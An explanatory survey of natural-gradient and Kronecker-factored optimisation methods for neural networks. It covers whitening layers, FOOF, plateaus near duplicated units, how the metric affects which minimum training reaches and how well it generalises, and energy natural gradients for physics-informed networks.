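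The original tests used three deep autoencoders, networks that compress images and then reconstruct them. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per step than a well-tuned version of gradient descent with momentum, and was also much faster in running time. Its batches grew from 1,000 examples to the full training set over the first 500 steps. But without its momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than the baseline. A more elaborate version that also links neighbouring layers made 25% to 40% more progress per step, but the extra computation offset much of the gain. The networks were small and trained on a single graphics card with 3 GB of memory, and the reported errors are training errors.

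*A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) extended K-FAC to convolution layers, which are common in image networks and apply the same weights at every position in an image. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that K-FAC reaches a global minimum for sufficiently wide two-layer networks, at a rate that depends on the condition number of the input correlation matrix. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports clear advantages for K-FAC on medium-sized models, with large batches, and when the number of steps matters more than the time per step. According to *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), researchers also use the factorisation outside optimisation, for example to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

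### Whitening inside the network

Martens and Grosse prove that an undamped K-FAC step is the same as a plain gradient step in a transformed network whose layer inputs and output gradients are centred and whitened. This suggests changing the network instead of the optimiser.

Desjardins, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Neural Networks*, did this for the inputs. Their layer computes

f(VU(a − c) + b),

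where c is the mean of the inputs a, U whitens them, and f is the layer's nonlinear function. Gradient descent trains only V and b. The program estimates c and U from a sample of the data and updates them at intervals. Changing U would change what the network computes, so V changes at the same time to keep the product VU the same, and b changes to make up for the new c.

Computing U takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width, so Desjardins and colleagues updated it only about once every 1,000 steps. *A Neural Network model with Bidirectional Whitening* (2017) notes that the method gradually drifts away from natural gradient descent between updates.

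In a small digit network, whitening the inputs cut the Fisher matrix's condition number by more than 95%, even though it ignored correlations in the gradients and between layers. On an eight-layer autoencoder, the method needed up to ten times fewer steps than the alternatives. It took 3.2 times as long as plain gradient descent for each pass through the data, but still reached a given error sooner.

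The results on image classification were closer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the method's test error was 7.32%, against 8.22% for batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity separately. On ImageNet, a much larger set with 1,000 classes, periodic whitening alone was unstable. A version that also rescaled individual units after every step learned faster than batch normalisation at the start and ended with a similar error, 28.9% against 28.6%. Desjardins and colleagues also tried whitening the gradients, but generally found this less stable in deep networks.

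### Learning the whitening matrix step by step

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Offergeld and Ahmad replace the occasional matrix decomposition with a small update after each example. A matrix M, which starts as the identity, turns a layer's inputs x into x̄ = Mx, and the layer applies its weights W to x̄. The update is

M ← M − η_M(x̄x̄ᵀ − I)M,

where η_M is a separate learning rate. On average M stops changing when E[x̄x̄ᵀ] = I, that is, when the inputs are white.

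The rule comes from minimising ¼‖MAMᵀ − I‖², the squared distance between the current correlation matrix and the identity. The plain gradient of this loss is (MAMᵀ − I)MA. The correlations in A distort it as they distort the gradient in the regression, so Offergeld and Ahmad multiply it on the right by A⁻¹, which removes the last factor. In the example with two inputs, M has to scale the direction with eigenvalue 1.9 by 0.73 and the one with eigenvalue 0.1 by 3.16. Near these values, the corrected rule reduces the errors in both scaling factors at the same rate, while the plain gradient would reduce the second error 19 times more slowly than the first.

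Every change to M also changes the network's predictions. Offergeld and Ahmad show that the resulting change in the loss can have either sign and any size, and that earlier methods of this kind limited the damage only by keeping η_M small. Their remedy is to correct W at the same time so that the product WM stays the same. With γ = 1 + η_M and h = Wx̄, the correction is

W ← W/γ + η_M hx̄ᵀ/(γ² − η_M γ x̄ᵀx̄).

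For example, with one input, let W = 2, M = 1, x = 3 and η_M = 0.01, so the output is 6. The update lowers M to 0.92, which alone would reduce the output to 5.52. The correction raises W to about 2.174, which restores the output to 6.

There is a limit to how fast the whitening can learn, although Offergeld and Ahmad write that it can now learn arbitrarily fast. If η_M x̄ᵀx̄ reaches γ, the denominator is zero and M is no longer invertible, so no correction exists. For n white inputs, x̄ᵀx̄ averages n, so η_M has to stay well below 1/n.

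### Three equivalent forms

The central theorem of the paper is that three procedures change the layer's overall map from inputs to outputs in exactly the same way.

In the first, the network has no extra matrix, and M only preconditions the gradient: W ← W − ηgxᵀMᵀM. Once the inputs are white, MᵀM equals A⁻¹, so this is the right-hand half of the K-FAC update. In the second, the network applies M in its forward pass, trains W by plain gradient descent and then makes the weight correction. The third replaces M with connections R between the units of a layer. The activity x̄ follows

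τ dx̄/dt = x − Rx̄,

where τ sets the speed, and settles at R⁻¹x. This is the same as Mx if R = M⁻¹, and a rule like the weight correction keeps R equal to this inverse without ever computing one.

Offergeld and Ahmad are interested in the third form as a model of the brain, where a connection can respond only to activity at its own two ends. They argue that their rules need only this local activity, and that inhibition between neurons might therefore make simple learning rules act like natural gradient descent. However, the rules as written are not quite local, because the denominator contains x̄ᵀx̄, a sum over the whole layer that every connection would need to receive.

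The equivalence is exact only when M changes after each example. For a batch of B examples, the weight correction requires inverting a B × B matrix, which no single connection could do. Offergeld and Ahmad point out that neither a nervous system nor an analogue device learns in batches, but their own experiments used batches of 128.

### Results on CIFAR

Offergeld and Ahmad trained two convolutional networks, a small one on CIFAR-10 and a larger one with five hidden layers on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They computed the gradients by backpropagation, feedback alignment, or a method whose backward weights share only the signs of the forward weights. For each combination of network, gradient method and optimiser, they ran 100 random trials to choose settings such as the learning rate, then trained five networks from different random seeds for 25 passes through the data.

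Whitening the inputs improved accuracy for all three ways of computing the gradient. Feedback alignment, whose gradients are the least accurate, gained the most, and backpropagation gained the least. With backpropagation and the sign-based method, whitening matched or outperformed the optimisers Shampoo and Muon. With feedback alignment, Muon did better than whitening. Offergeld and Ahmad attribute this to feedback alignment's updates, which also tend to vary in too few directions. Whitening the inputs cannot correct this, but Muon can because it acts on the gradient.

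They also tested a form of predictive coding, a learning method that uses only local signals but estimates the gradient better than feedback alignment does. The table gives test accuracy in percent for three deeper networks.

| Network and data | Predictive coding | With whitening | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-7, CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| VGG-7, CIFAR-100 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 65.1 |
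| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-100 | 60.7 | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 71.5 |

Whitening improved predictive coding in every row of the table, and in three rows the result exceeded backpropagation's. But the backpropagation runs had no whitening, so the table doesn't show that predictive coding is a better way to compute gradients. The whitened version also had one more setting to tune, η_M, while the other settings came from an earlier paper.

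The comparison with other optimisers measures training in passes through the data, not time. On CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, one pass took 4.0 seconds with plain gradient descent, 5.8 with Muon, 17.6 with whitening and 23.2 with Shampoo. Whitening also needs memory for M, which has about 5.3 million entries in the last convolutional layer of the larger network, 4.5 times as many as the layer's weights. After training, M can be multiplied into W, so the finished network runs as fast as it would without whitening. Whitening leaves the network's function unchanged, so it removes no information from the inputs, but it may still affect how well the network generalises.

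### When K-FAC beats the exact natural gradient

In *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, Benzing (2022) trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and found that K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than natural gradient descent using the exact Fisher matrix of each batch. This was true for both handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. If K-FAC worked because it approximates the natural gradient, the exact natural gradient should have worked at least as well.

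K-FAC still beat the natural gradient when Benzing restricted K-FAC to the current batch, and when the natural gradient used larger batches for its Fisher matrix. Its advantage therefore did not depend on the extra data it usually gets by averaging its factors over many batches. Benzing also reduced the training set to 1,000 images to compute the gradient, the Fisher matrix and its inverse exactly. The natural gradient now beat plain gradient descent with momentum, but K-FAC beat both.

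Treating the layers separately does not explain K-FAC's advantage either. K-FAC also outperformed the natural gradient in a network with only one layer, and it outperformed a natural gradient that used the exact matrix for each layer. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since Benzing searched for the best step size and damping separately for each method. Adding the adaptive damping and momentum of Martens and Grosse to the natural gradient did not improve it much.

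The factored damping turned out to be decisive. With ordinary damping, K-FAC performed about as well as plain gradient descent with momentum. Benzing's explanation is that strong damping of the gradient factor S makes it nearly a multiple of the identity. What remains is the correction for the inputs:

W ← W − η(∇_W L)(A + λI)⁻¹.

This update also has a derivation of its own. Suppose we want the outputs s of a layer, instead of its weights, to move along their negative gradient. No weight change can do this exactly for every example, so we choose the ΔW that comes closest:

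minimise E[‖ΔW a + ηg‖²] + λ‖ΔW‖²,

where g now comes from the observed labels and the second term is damping. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update above. Benzing calls it gradient descent on neurons and names the optimiser FOOF.

If this explanation is right, dropping S should do no harm. Benzing trained a network with K-FAC and checked at each step how far the loss on the current batch would have fallen without S. In every setting, it would have fallen at least as far as with it. When the two methods were run separately, FOOF usually did better than K-FAC, and each FOOF step took about two-thirds as long. However, K-FAC did slightly better overall on a set of autoencoders like those in the original K-FAC tests.

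The earlier example with two outcomes suggests one reason S can be harmful. When the prediction was confident but wrong, dividing the log-loss gradient by the Fisher information made the step far too long. With a constant input of 1, A is 1 and S is the whole Fisher information, so an update that leaves out S avoids the problem.

Other results support this. Desjardins and colleagues found that whitening only the inputs was more stable than whitening both the inputs and the gradients. *ISAAC Newton* (Petersen, Sutter and colleagues, 2023) obtained a good preconditioner from the layer inputs alone, with little extra computation when the batch is smaller than the number of neurons. But Muon's better performance under feedback alignment suggests that correcting the gradient side matters when the gradients are poor.

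Benzing describes FOOF as a first-order method because its preconditioner contains no derivatives of the loss. FOOF still has a metric, in which the squared length of ΔW is E[‖ΔW a‖²], the average squared change in the layer's outputs. This is Heskes's formula with S replaced by the identity. *Simple Linear Neuron Boosting* (2025) uses a similar metric based on the change in each neuron's output, and places it between the Euclidean metric of gradient descent and the metric of the full natural gradient. So Benzing's experiments are evidence against the Fisher matrix as the explanation for K-FAC's speed, but they support measuring a weight change by its effect on each layer's outputs.

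The evidence comes from small image networks and mostly concerns training loss, although lower training loss usually went with higher validation accuracy. Benzing expects the same explanation to hold for other optimisers built on Kronecker factors, but did not test them.

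## Networks with redundant parameters

The update G⁻¹∇L requires the metric matrix G to be invertible. In neural networks it often isn't, because some parameter changes leave every prediction the same and so have length zero in output space. This redundancy creates regions where plain gradient descent almost stops. It also lets many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, and the metric may affect which of them training reaches.

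### Parameter changes that alter nothing

Take a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁ᵀx) + v₂φ(w₂ᵀx),

where w₁ and w₂ are the input weights of the units, v₁ and v₂ are their output weights, and φ is a smooth function such as tanh. If w₁ and w₂ both equal w, the output is (v₁ + v₂)φ(wᵀx). Raising v₁ and lowering v₂ by the same amount then changes nothing. To first order, moving w₁ by v₂s and w₂ by −v₁s changes nothing either, for any vector s. With n inputs, the network has 2n + 2 parameters, and n + 1 independent directions have length zero.

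Classifiers have a simpler redundancy. They often compute one logit per class and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes and equal logits, the Fisher matrix with respect to the logits is

F = [[¼, −¼], [−¼, ¼]].

Its eigenvalue is ½ along (1, −1) and zero along (1, 1), since adding the same number to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

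A metric computed from n training examples is also singular if the network has more than n parameters. Let J be the Jacobian of the predictions on these examples, with one row per example. JᵀJ has rank at most n, so with 1,000 examples and a million parameters, at least 999,000 independent directions have length zero. A move in one of these directions may change the predictions on new inputs, unlike a trade-off between duplicated units.

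The usual substitute for the missing inverse is the pseudo-inverse G⁺, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. For squared error, the gradient is a multiple of Jᵀe, where e is the vector of prediction errors. Any change d with Jd = 0 satisfies dᵀJᵀe = 0, so the gradient has no component in the directions of length zero, and the pseudo-inverse discards none of it. Raykov and Veiga (2026), in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, prove the same for every gradient that is an average of ∇log p times some number. In these cases, many steps minimise gᵀd + dᵀGd/(2η), and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the shortest Euclidean length.

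In the softmax example, the log-loss gradient is (−½, ½) if the first class is correct. With η = 1, the pseudo-inverse gives the step (1, −1), and damping with λ = 0.1 gives (0.83, −0.83).

Eigenvalues that are almost zero cause more trouble. If two units nearly coincide, an eigenvalue might be 10⁻⁶, and the pseudo-inverse then multiplies that component of the gradient by a million. Damping with λ = 0.001 keeps the factor below 1,000. A program can also treat eigenvalues below some cutoff as zero, but then the step in a direction jumps between huge and zero when its eigenvalue crosses the cutoff. Damping can do worse than the pseudo-inverse if a program estimates G and the gradient from different examples. The gradient can then have a component in a direction where G is zero, which the pseudo-inverse drops but damping multiplies by 1/λ.

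### Why plain descent stalls near duplicated units

Suppose the data call for two different hidden units, and let w̄ and v̄ be the weights of the best network with only one. At the best one-unit network the gradient is zero, which for squared error means

E[eφ(w̄ᵀx)] = 0 and E[eφ′(w̄ᵀx)x] = 0,

where e is the prediction error. Now split the unit into two copies with w₁ = w₂ = w̄ and v₁ + v₂ = v̄. The derivatives with respect to v₁ and v₂ both equal the first average. Those with respect to w₁ and w₂ equal the second average times v₁ and v₂. All of them are zero, so plain descent stops at every such split, and the splits form a whole line of points.

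Near this line descent is slow. Let u = w₂ − w₁, v = v₁ + v₂, and let w be the average of w₁ and w₂ weighted by v₁ and v₂. An expansion that Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018) use in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP* amounts to

f(x) ≈ vφ(wᵀx) + (v₁v₂/(2v))φ″(wᵀx)(uᵀx)².

The output depends on the square of u, so the gradient with respect to u shrinks in proportion to u.

A model with one parameter shows the effect. Let the prediction be u² and the target 1, so the loss is ½(u² − 1)². At u = 0.01 the error is almost 1, but the gradient is only −0.02. The pullback metric is G = 4u², and the natural gradient step with η = 1 is

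d = (1 − u²)/(2u),

which is about 50. With infinitely small steps, the prediction would move steadily from 0.0001 to 1. The full step instead takes it to about 2,500, whereas damping with λ = 0.1 shortens the step to 0.2. At u = 0 exactly, the gradient and G both vanish, and neither a pseudo-inverse nor damping produces any movement.

In 2000 Fukumizu and Amari computed the Hessian along the line of splits in a network and found that in some cases one stretch attracts the parameters while another has directions in which they can escape. Noise in the gradient then moves the parameters along the line until they reach the stretch where they can escape. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) distinguishes this kind of plateau from the general slowing near the line, which it describes as more relevant in practice.

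Larger networks may be less prone to such traps. Amari, Ozeki and colleagues prove that connecting pairs of units within a larger network removes the attracting stretches, provided the best solution lies elsewhere. Many saddle points with very small curvature remain, so plain gradient descent can still be slow. Their formulas apply to smooth, S-shaped units but not to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged.

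### How the natural gradient behaves there

Amari had only suggested in 1998 that the natural gradient might remove plateaus. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, worked out the average path of both methods in three small models. In the simplest, each observation consists of three numbers with normal noise of variance 1, and the mean lies on a cone:

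μ = ξ(1, cos θ, sin θ).

At the tip, where ξ = 0, the angle θ has no effect, just as input weights have no effect when a unit's output weight is zero. If the true mean is (1, 1, 0), the solution is ξ = 1 and θ = 0. In the limit of small steps, plain descent follows

dξ/dt = 1 + cos θ − 2ξ, dθ/dt = −ξ sin θ.

The Fisher matrix is diag(2, ξ²), so the natural gradient gives

dξ/dt = (1 + cos θ)/2 − ξ, dθ/dt = −(sin θ)/ξ.

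If θ starts near 180°, both methods first pull ξ towards zero. Plain descent then turns very slowly, because its turning rate is proportional to ξ, while the natural gradient turns faster the closer it is to the tip. At ξ = 0.1 and θ = 90°, plain descent turns at 0.1 radians per unit of time and the natural gradient at 10.

In simulations started from ξ = 1.5 and θ = 150°, the loss clearly plateaued under plain descent but not under the natural gradient. Amari, Park and Ozeki found the same difference in a network with one hidden unit. They also tested a mixture of two normal distributions, estimating each average gradient from a million samples, and only plain descent was slow near the singularity. All three models had only two free parameters, and averaging removed almost all the noise from the gradients.

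In *Natural gradient descent for on-line learning*, Rattray, Saad and Amari (1998) used statistical physics to study a student network that learns from examples labelled by a teacher network, seeing each example only once. When the number of inputs is very large, the average course of training depends only on the overlaps between weight vectors, so a small set of differential equations describes it. They found that the natural gradient was faster than ordinary gradient descent both early and late in training, and that its training time grew more slowly with the complexity of the task.

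Rattray and Saad's *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks* describes the plateau as a stage where every student unit resembles all the teacher units about equally. The error cannot fall much further until the student units specialise. With two units and a very small learning rate, the plateau disappears under natural gradient descent but still dominates training under plain gradient descent. At larger learning rates, noise from single examples produces a plateau for natural gradient descent too.

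Rattray and Saad therefore compared natural gradient descent with plain gradient descent, using the best learning-rate schedule for each. With K hidden units in both student and teacher, the time to escape the plateau grows as K² for the natural gradient, while an earlier analysis had found K^(8/3) for plain descent. With eight times as many units, escape therefore takes 64 times as long for the natural gradient and 256 times as long for plain descent. This modest gain was derived under idealised conditions: the inputs are independent and normal, the labels have no noise, the teacher's units are orthogonal and equally strong, and the exact Fisher matrix is available. The calculation also assumes that all student units follow the same course. The best learning rate falls as K⁻² on the plateau but only as K⁻¹ later, so a fixed rate suits neither phase well.

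The natural gradient's advantage is larger when the student has more units than the teacher. With two student units and one teacher unit, Rattray and Saad saw no obvious plateau under the natural gradient. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) found that under plain descent the plateau lengthens in proportion to the number of student units. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that similar teacher units also prolong the plateau under plain descent, whereas the natural gradient has no plateau at low learning rates, however similar the units are.

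A result in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models* (Esser and Nielsen, 2022) seems to contradict these findings. Esser and Nielsen fit two normal distributions whose true means coincide or nearly do. They state that both plain and natural gradient descent become arbitrarily slow there, and that using one mean and the difference between the means as parameters restores a steady rate. This cannot be right for the undamped natural gradient, because the change of parameters is linear and so leaves the method's path unchanged. In their own simulation, the natural gradient matched the predicted rate with both sets of parameters, although the second was numerically stable for longer.

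The one-parameter model supports the more favourable view. If the target is 0 instead of 1, the solution lies at the singular point. In the limit of small steps, plain gradient descent follows du/dt = −2u³ and takes about 2,475 units of time to reduce u from 0.1 to 0.01. Natural gradient descent follows du/dt = −u/2 and takes about 4.6 units for the same reduction.

### A nearly singular memory network

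An associative memory stores patterns and retrieves them from incomplete or noisy versions. Tamamori (2026), in *Geometry of learning dynamics*, compared the two methods in such a network with 50 neurons and 100 random patterns. Each neuron has one weight per pattern, and a kernel function measures the similarity between patterns. When the kernel treats even quite different patterns as similar, one eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is far larger than the rest, and the matrix is nearly singular.

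In this setting, plain descent oscillated along the steepest direction, and its path was about 8.9 times as long as the straight line from start to finish. For the natural gradient, with a damping of 0.001, the ratio was about 1.0. With a more local kernel, the eigenvalues were less uneven, and both paths were nearly straight.

Both methods used a learning rate of 0.1, so plain descent was unstable wherever the curvature exceeded 20. The loss here is convex and hard to minimize because its curvature is uneven, so the comparison resembles the tilted quadratic more than the plateaus.

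### Why training errors shrink at equal rates

Having more parameters than data also has an advantage, because the network can then adjust its training predictions independently. Let e be the vector of errors on n training examples and ½eᵀe the loss. A small parameter change d changes e by Jd. Plain descent uses d = −ηJᵀe, so

e ← (I − ηJJᵀ)e.

The errors shrink at rates set by the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. The natural gradient step with the pseudo-inverse is

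d = −ηJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e,

provided that JJᵀ has an inverse. Multiplying by J gives −ηe, and hence

e ← (1 − η)e.

Each natural gradient step shrinks every error by the same fraction. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues of JJᵀ are 100 and 1, plain descent takes 346 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold, as it did on the tilted quadratic, while the natural gradient takes only 10 at η = ½. The program also has to invert only an n × n matrix, however many parameters the network has.

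This calculation is exact for a linear model. In a nonlinear network, J changes during training, so it may no longer hold. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019) prove that the errors still shrink at a steady rate if the rows of J are linearly independent at the start and J changes little while the parameters move. They show that both conditions hold with high probability for two-layer ReLU networks with enough hidden units, if no two training inputs are parallel. In such wide networks, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data.

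The assumption that the Jacobian barely changes limits the result. A network that satisfies it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, but much of the interest in neural networks is in the features they learn. The theorem also covers only the training error, and it assumes an exact metric computed over the whole training set rather than one estimated from small batches.

Deep linear networks allow J to change a great deal. Such a network multiplies its input by a product of matrices,

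W = W_L⋯W₂W₁,

so it can represent only linear functions, but its loss isn't convex in the separate matrices. Bernacchia, Lengyel and Hennequin (2018), in *Exact natural gradient in deep linear networks*, derived the natural gradient for this case and proved that the loss falls exponentially to the global minimum. The reason is the same as before. If small changes to the layers can produce any small change in W, the natural gradient moves the product straight towards the best matrix W*:

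dW/dt = −(W − W*).

The excess loss then falls as e^(−2t), regardless of how the inputs are correlated or how many layers there are. The argument assumes very small steps, and it fails if a layer is too narrow or a matrix loses rank during training.

Suppose a network multiplies a single input by four weights whose product should be 1. Each weight starts at 0.1, so the product starts at 0.0001. In the limit of small steps, plain gradient descent takes about 50 units of time to halve the error, while natural gradient descent takes 0.7. Plain descent is slow because the gradient for each weight contains the product of the other three, which is initially 0.001.

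Offergeld and Ahmad cite this work to justify treating layers separately. If every matrix is invertible, each layer's own natural gradient step produces the whole required change in W. Updating all L layers at once produces L times that change, which a smaller step size corrects.

### How the metric selects a minimum

These results concern how quickly a network fits its training data. If several parameter settings fit perfectly, the metric can also determine which one training reaches. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, x = (2, 1) with y = 5. Every point on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 has zero loss.

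If the weights start at zero, they remain a multiple of (2, 1), because the plain gradient is always a multiple of x. The only such multiple that fits the example is (2, 1).

Now suppose that, across the population of inputs, the two components of x have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and ¼. Averaging xxᵀ over this population gives the metric G = diag(1, ¼). For the input x = (2, 1), every step is then a multiple of G⁻¹x = (2, 4), and descent ends at (1.25, 2.5).

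A training program rarely knows the population. If it builds the metric from the training example alone, it gets

xxᵀ = [[4, 2], [2, 1]].

This matrix is singular, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is 5, along x. The first gradient is −5x. The pseudo-inverse divides it by 5, so a single step with η = 1 moves the weights to x = (2, 1), where plain descent also ends. Damping divides by 5 + λ instead, which changes the length of each step but not its direction, so the end point is again (2, 1). Only the population metric leads to a different solution.

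*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for linear models with fewer examples than weights. If the weights w start at zero, descent under a constant metric G converges to the perfect fit to the training data with the smallest wᵀGw. Plain gradient descent therefore finds the smallest weights, while descent under the population metric, which is averaged over the full data distribution, finds the function with the smallest average squared output. Descent under a metric built from the training examples reaches the same solution as plain gradient descent, whether the metric is damped or inverted with a pseudo-inverse.

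### Which solution generalises better

In the example, the average squared error on new inputs is

(w₁ − w₁*)² + ¼(w₂ − w₂*)²,

where w* stands for the true weights. Which end point is better depends on w* and on the noise. The table gives this error averaged over true weights that vary independently around zero, and the error that label noise of variance 1 adds.

| Source of error | Plain descent | Population metric |
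|---|---|---|
| True weights with variances 1 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| True weights with variances 1 and 4 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Label noise | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Plain descent does better if the true weights tend to be equally large, while descent under the population metric does better if the input that varies less tends to have the larger weight. Descent under the population metric is always less sensitive to noise.

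Amari, Ba and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They study linear models in which the numbers of weights and examples are both very large, with γ > 1 weights per example. Among a broad class of constant preconditioners, the inverse population Fisher matrix minimises the error due to label noise of variance σ², reducing it to σ²/(γ − 1). A different preconditioner minimises the error from not knowing the true weights, and it depends on how large those weights are in each direction. Since these sizes are usually unknown, no preconditioner can be identified as best in advance. If the model cannot represent the true function, the part it misses acts much like extra noise, which favours the population Fisher metric.

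A compromise between natural gradient and plain descent can do better than either. Damping the population metric, or raising it to a power between 0 and 1, gradually moves the solution towards that of plain descent. Stopping early also helps, because the error due to noise keeps growing during training. Early stopping can favour plain descent even when the natural gradient has the better end point. In a related model, Amari, Ba and colleagues show that a suitably damped update with early stopping reaches the best possible rate of test error in a number of steps proportional to log n, whereas plain descent needs a power of n.

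They also tested small networks on image data. For the noise test, a teacher network labelled 1,024 images, and a student with 80 hidden units learned to reproduce its outputs. Another 100,000 unlabelled images, some of them altered copies, were used to estimate the population Fisher matrix. As the labels became noisier, test error rose faster with plain gradient descent than with natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent also generalised better when the teacher was too complex for the student, or when the function to learn relied on directions in which the student's Fisher matrix was small. With fewer unlabelled images, its results moved closer to those of plain descent, as the theory predicts. The linear theory does not strictly apply to these networks. Few practical optimisers use extra data to estimate their metric.

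Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues raised a stronger objection in 2021. They considered models whose first layer is fully connected and starts with no preferred direction. Such a model can generalise only by using the inner products between examples, and whitening removes information from these. In the extreme case, where there are no more examples than input dimensions, whitening the training and test inputs together makes all inner products between different examples zero. A linear model that starts from zero has weights that combine the training inputs, so it then predicts zero for every test input. In their experiments, whitening and unregularised second-order methods harmed generalisation, but regularised second-order methods could keep much of the speed with less harm, and sometimes improved generalisation.

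Offergeld and Ahmad reply that their whitened networks can express exactly the same functions as ordinary ones. But the objection concerns which function training selects, so this doesn't answer it. With x = (2, 1), both metrics allowed every pair of weights, yet they led to different pairs. The accuracy gains in their image experiments are a better reply, because they show that whitening need not hurt when data are plentiful.

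The effect of whitening also depends on the data used to compute it. In a linear model with fewer examples than weights, whitening computed from the training inputs alone does not change where full training ends, for the same reason that the metric xxᵀ does not change it in the example. Any harm from this whitening would have to come from stopping early or from nonlinear layers.

Recent tests add little to this evidence. Tamamori's natural gradient runs ended with a lower loss on held-out patterns than plain descent, which Tamamori attributes to the straighter path. But the training loss includes a penalty on the weights that makes it strictly convex, so both methods would reach the same solution if they ran long enough. The gap suggests that plain descent had not converged. Random patterns also give a network very little to generalise from. Raykov and Veiga report faster convergence and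 more accurate sampling in GFlowNets, programs that learn to build objects step by step with probabilities proportional to a given reward. The reward function defines the target in this setting, so their results mainly concern the speed of learning and provide little evidence about overfitting a fixed dataset.

*Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) suggests why such comparisons depend on when training stops. In its description, a network with two hidden units passes near two saddles during training, first on a plateau and then in a region near the optimum, before settling at an overfitted solution. A faster optimiser can reach both the near-optimal region and the overfitted solution sooner, so comparing two methods after the same number of steps may favour either one.

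## Neural networks that solve physical equations

Most networks are too large for an exact natural gradient step, but researchers in scientific computing use nearly exact steps to train networks to satisfy a differential equation or to represent the state of a quantum system. In both tasks the loss landscape is badly skewed, and an answer correct to three digits may be of little use.

### Why derivatives stretch the loss

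A physics-informed neural network takes a position x as input and outputs u(x), its guess at the solution of a differential equation. The training data contain no correct answers, so the loss measures how badly the guess violates the equation at a set of sample points. For the Poisson equation −Δu = f, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u, this violation is the residual Δu + f. The loss is the average squared residual inside the region plus the average squared error on its boundary.

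A one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. Take −u″ = f between 0 and π, with u = 0 at both ends, and replace the network by a sum of ten sine waves, u = Σc_k sin kx. Differentiating sin kx twice multiplies it by −k², so the loss, suitably scaled, is

L = ½Σ(f_k − k²c_k)²,

where f_k is the coefficient of sin kx in f. The curvature along c_k is k⁴, which runs from 1 to 10,000. Plain gradient descent with the best fixed step size would take 34,539 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold. The cause is that a ripple of height 0.01 in sin 10x hardly changes u, but it changes u″ by 1.

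Squaring the residual squares the condition number. The equation multiplies c_k by k², which varies by a factor of 100, so the squared loss has a condition number of 10,000. Müller and Zeinhofer (2023), in *Achieving High Accuracy with PINNs via Energy Natural Gradient Descent*, give this effect as one reason why standard optimisers rarely get the relative error much below 10⁻³. The solutions of some equations also minimise a physical energy, and the deep Ritz method trains a network to minimise that energy directly. In the example, the energy has curvature k² along c_k, so κ is 100.

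### A metric that contains the equation

In the sine example, a pullback metric based on changes in the residual lets natural gradient descent reach the solution in one step. The average squared change in the residual is proportional to Σk⁴d_k², which matches the curvature exactly. A metric based on changes in the output u would not help, because the average squared change in u is proportional to Σd_k². That metric is a multiple of the identity, so κ stays at 10,000.

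Müller and Zeinhofer generalise this choice. They treat the loss as a function E(u) of the entire function u and use its second derivative as the inner product. The resulting metric matrix is

G_ij = D²E(u)(∂_iu, ∂_ju),

where ∂_iu is the change in u per unit change in θ_i. They call G⁺∇L the energy natural gradient. For a linear equation, G is JᵀJ up to a constant factor, where J is the Jacobian of the residuals at the sample points (including those on the boundary), so the update is a Gauss–Newton step.

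Their main theorem describes what the step does to u. Suppose the equation is linear with exact solution u*, and write a(v, w) for the inner product D²E(v, w). The loss is then ½a(u − u*, u − u*) plus a constant, and its partial derivatives are a(u − u*, ∂_iu). A parameter step d changes u by v = Σd_i∂_iu to first order. With η = 1, the equation Gd = −∇L therefore says that

a(v − (u* − u), ∂_iu) = 0 for every i.

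The ideal correction is u* − u, and v is its orthogonal projection onto the changes the network can make. This makes v the best available approximation to the ideal correction. The program can compute G and ∇L from the residuals, without u*. For a nonlinear equation, the Newton step in function space replaces u* − u.

Bai and colleagues point out a gap in the usual account of such projections. If the loss involves only a finite set of data points and distance is the average squared change in the function, the gradient in function space doesn't exist, because it would have to be a sum of infinitely narrow spikes at the data points. Sobolev metrics, which also count changes in the function's derivatives, give a proper gradient if they include enough derivatives.

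But a metric that includes derivatives can still work poorly. Müller and Zeinhofer tried natural gradient descent with a Sobolev metric on the two-dimensional Poisson equation, and it failed to converge. A likely reason is that functions such as e^(−ky) sin kx satisfy Δu = 0, so they affect the loss only through the boundary, while their second derivatives grow as k². Adding such a function is therefore a very long move under the Sobolev metric, although the loss has little curvature in that direction.

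### Errors and run times

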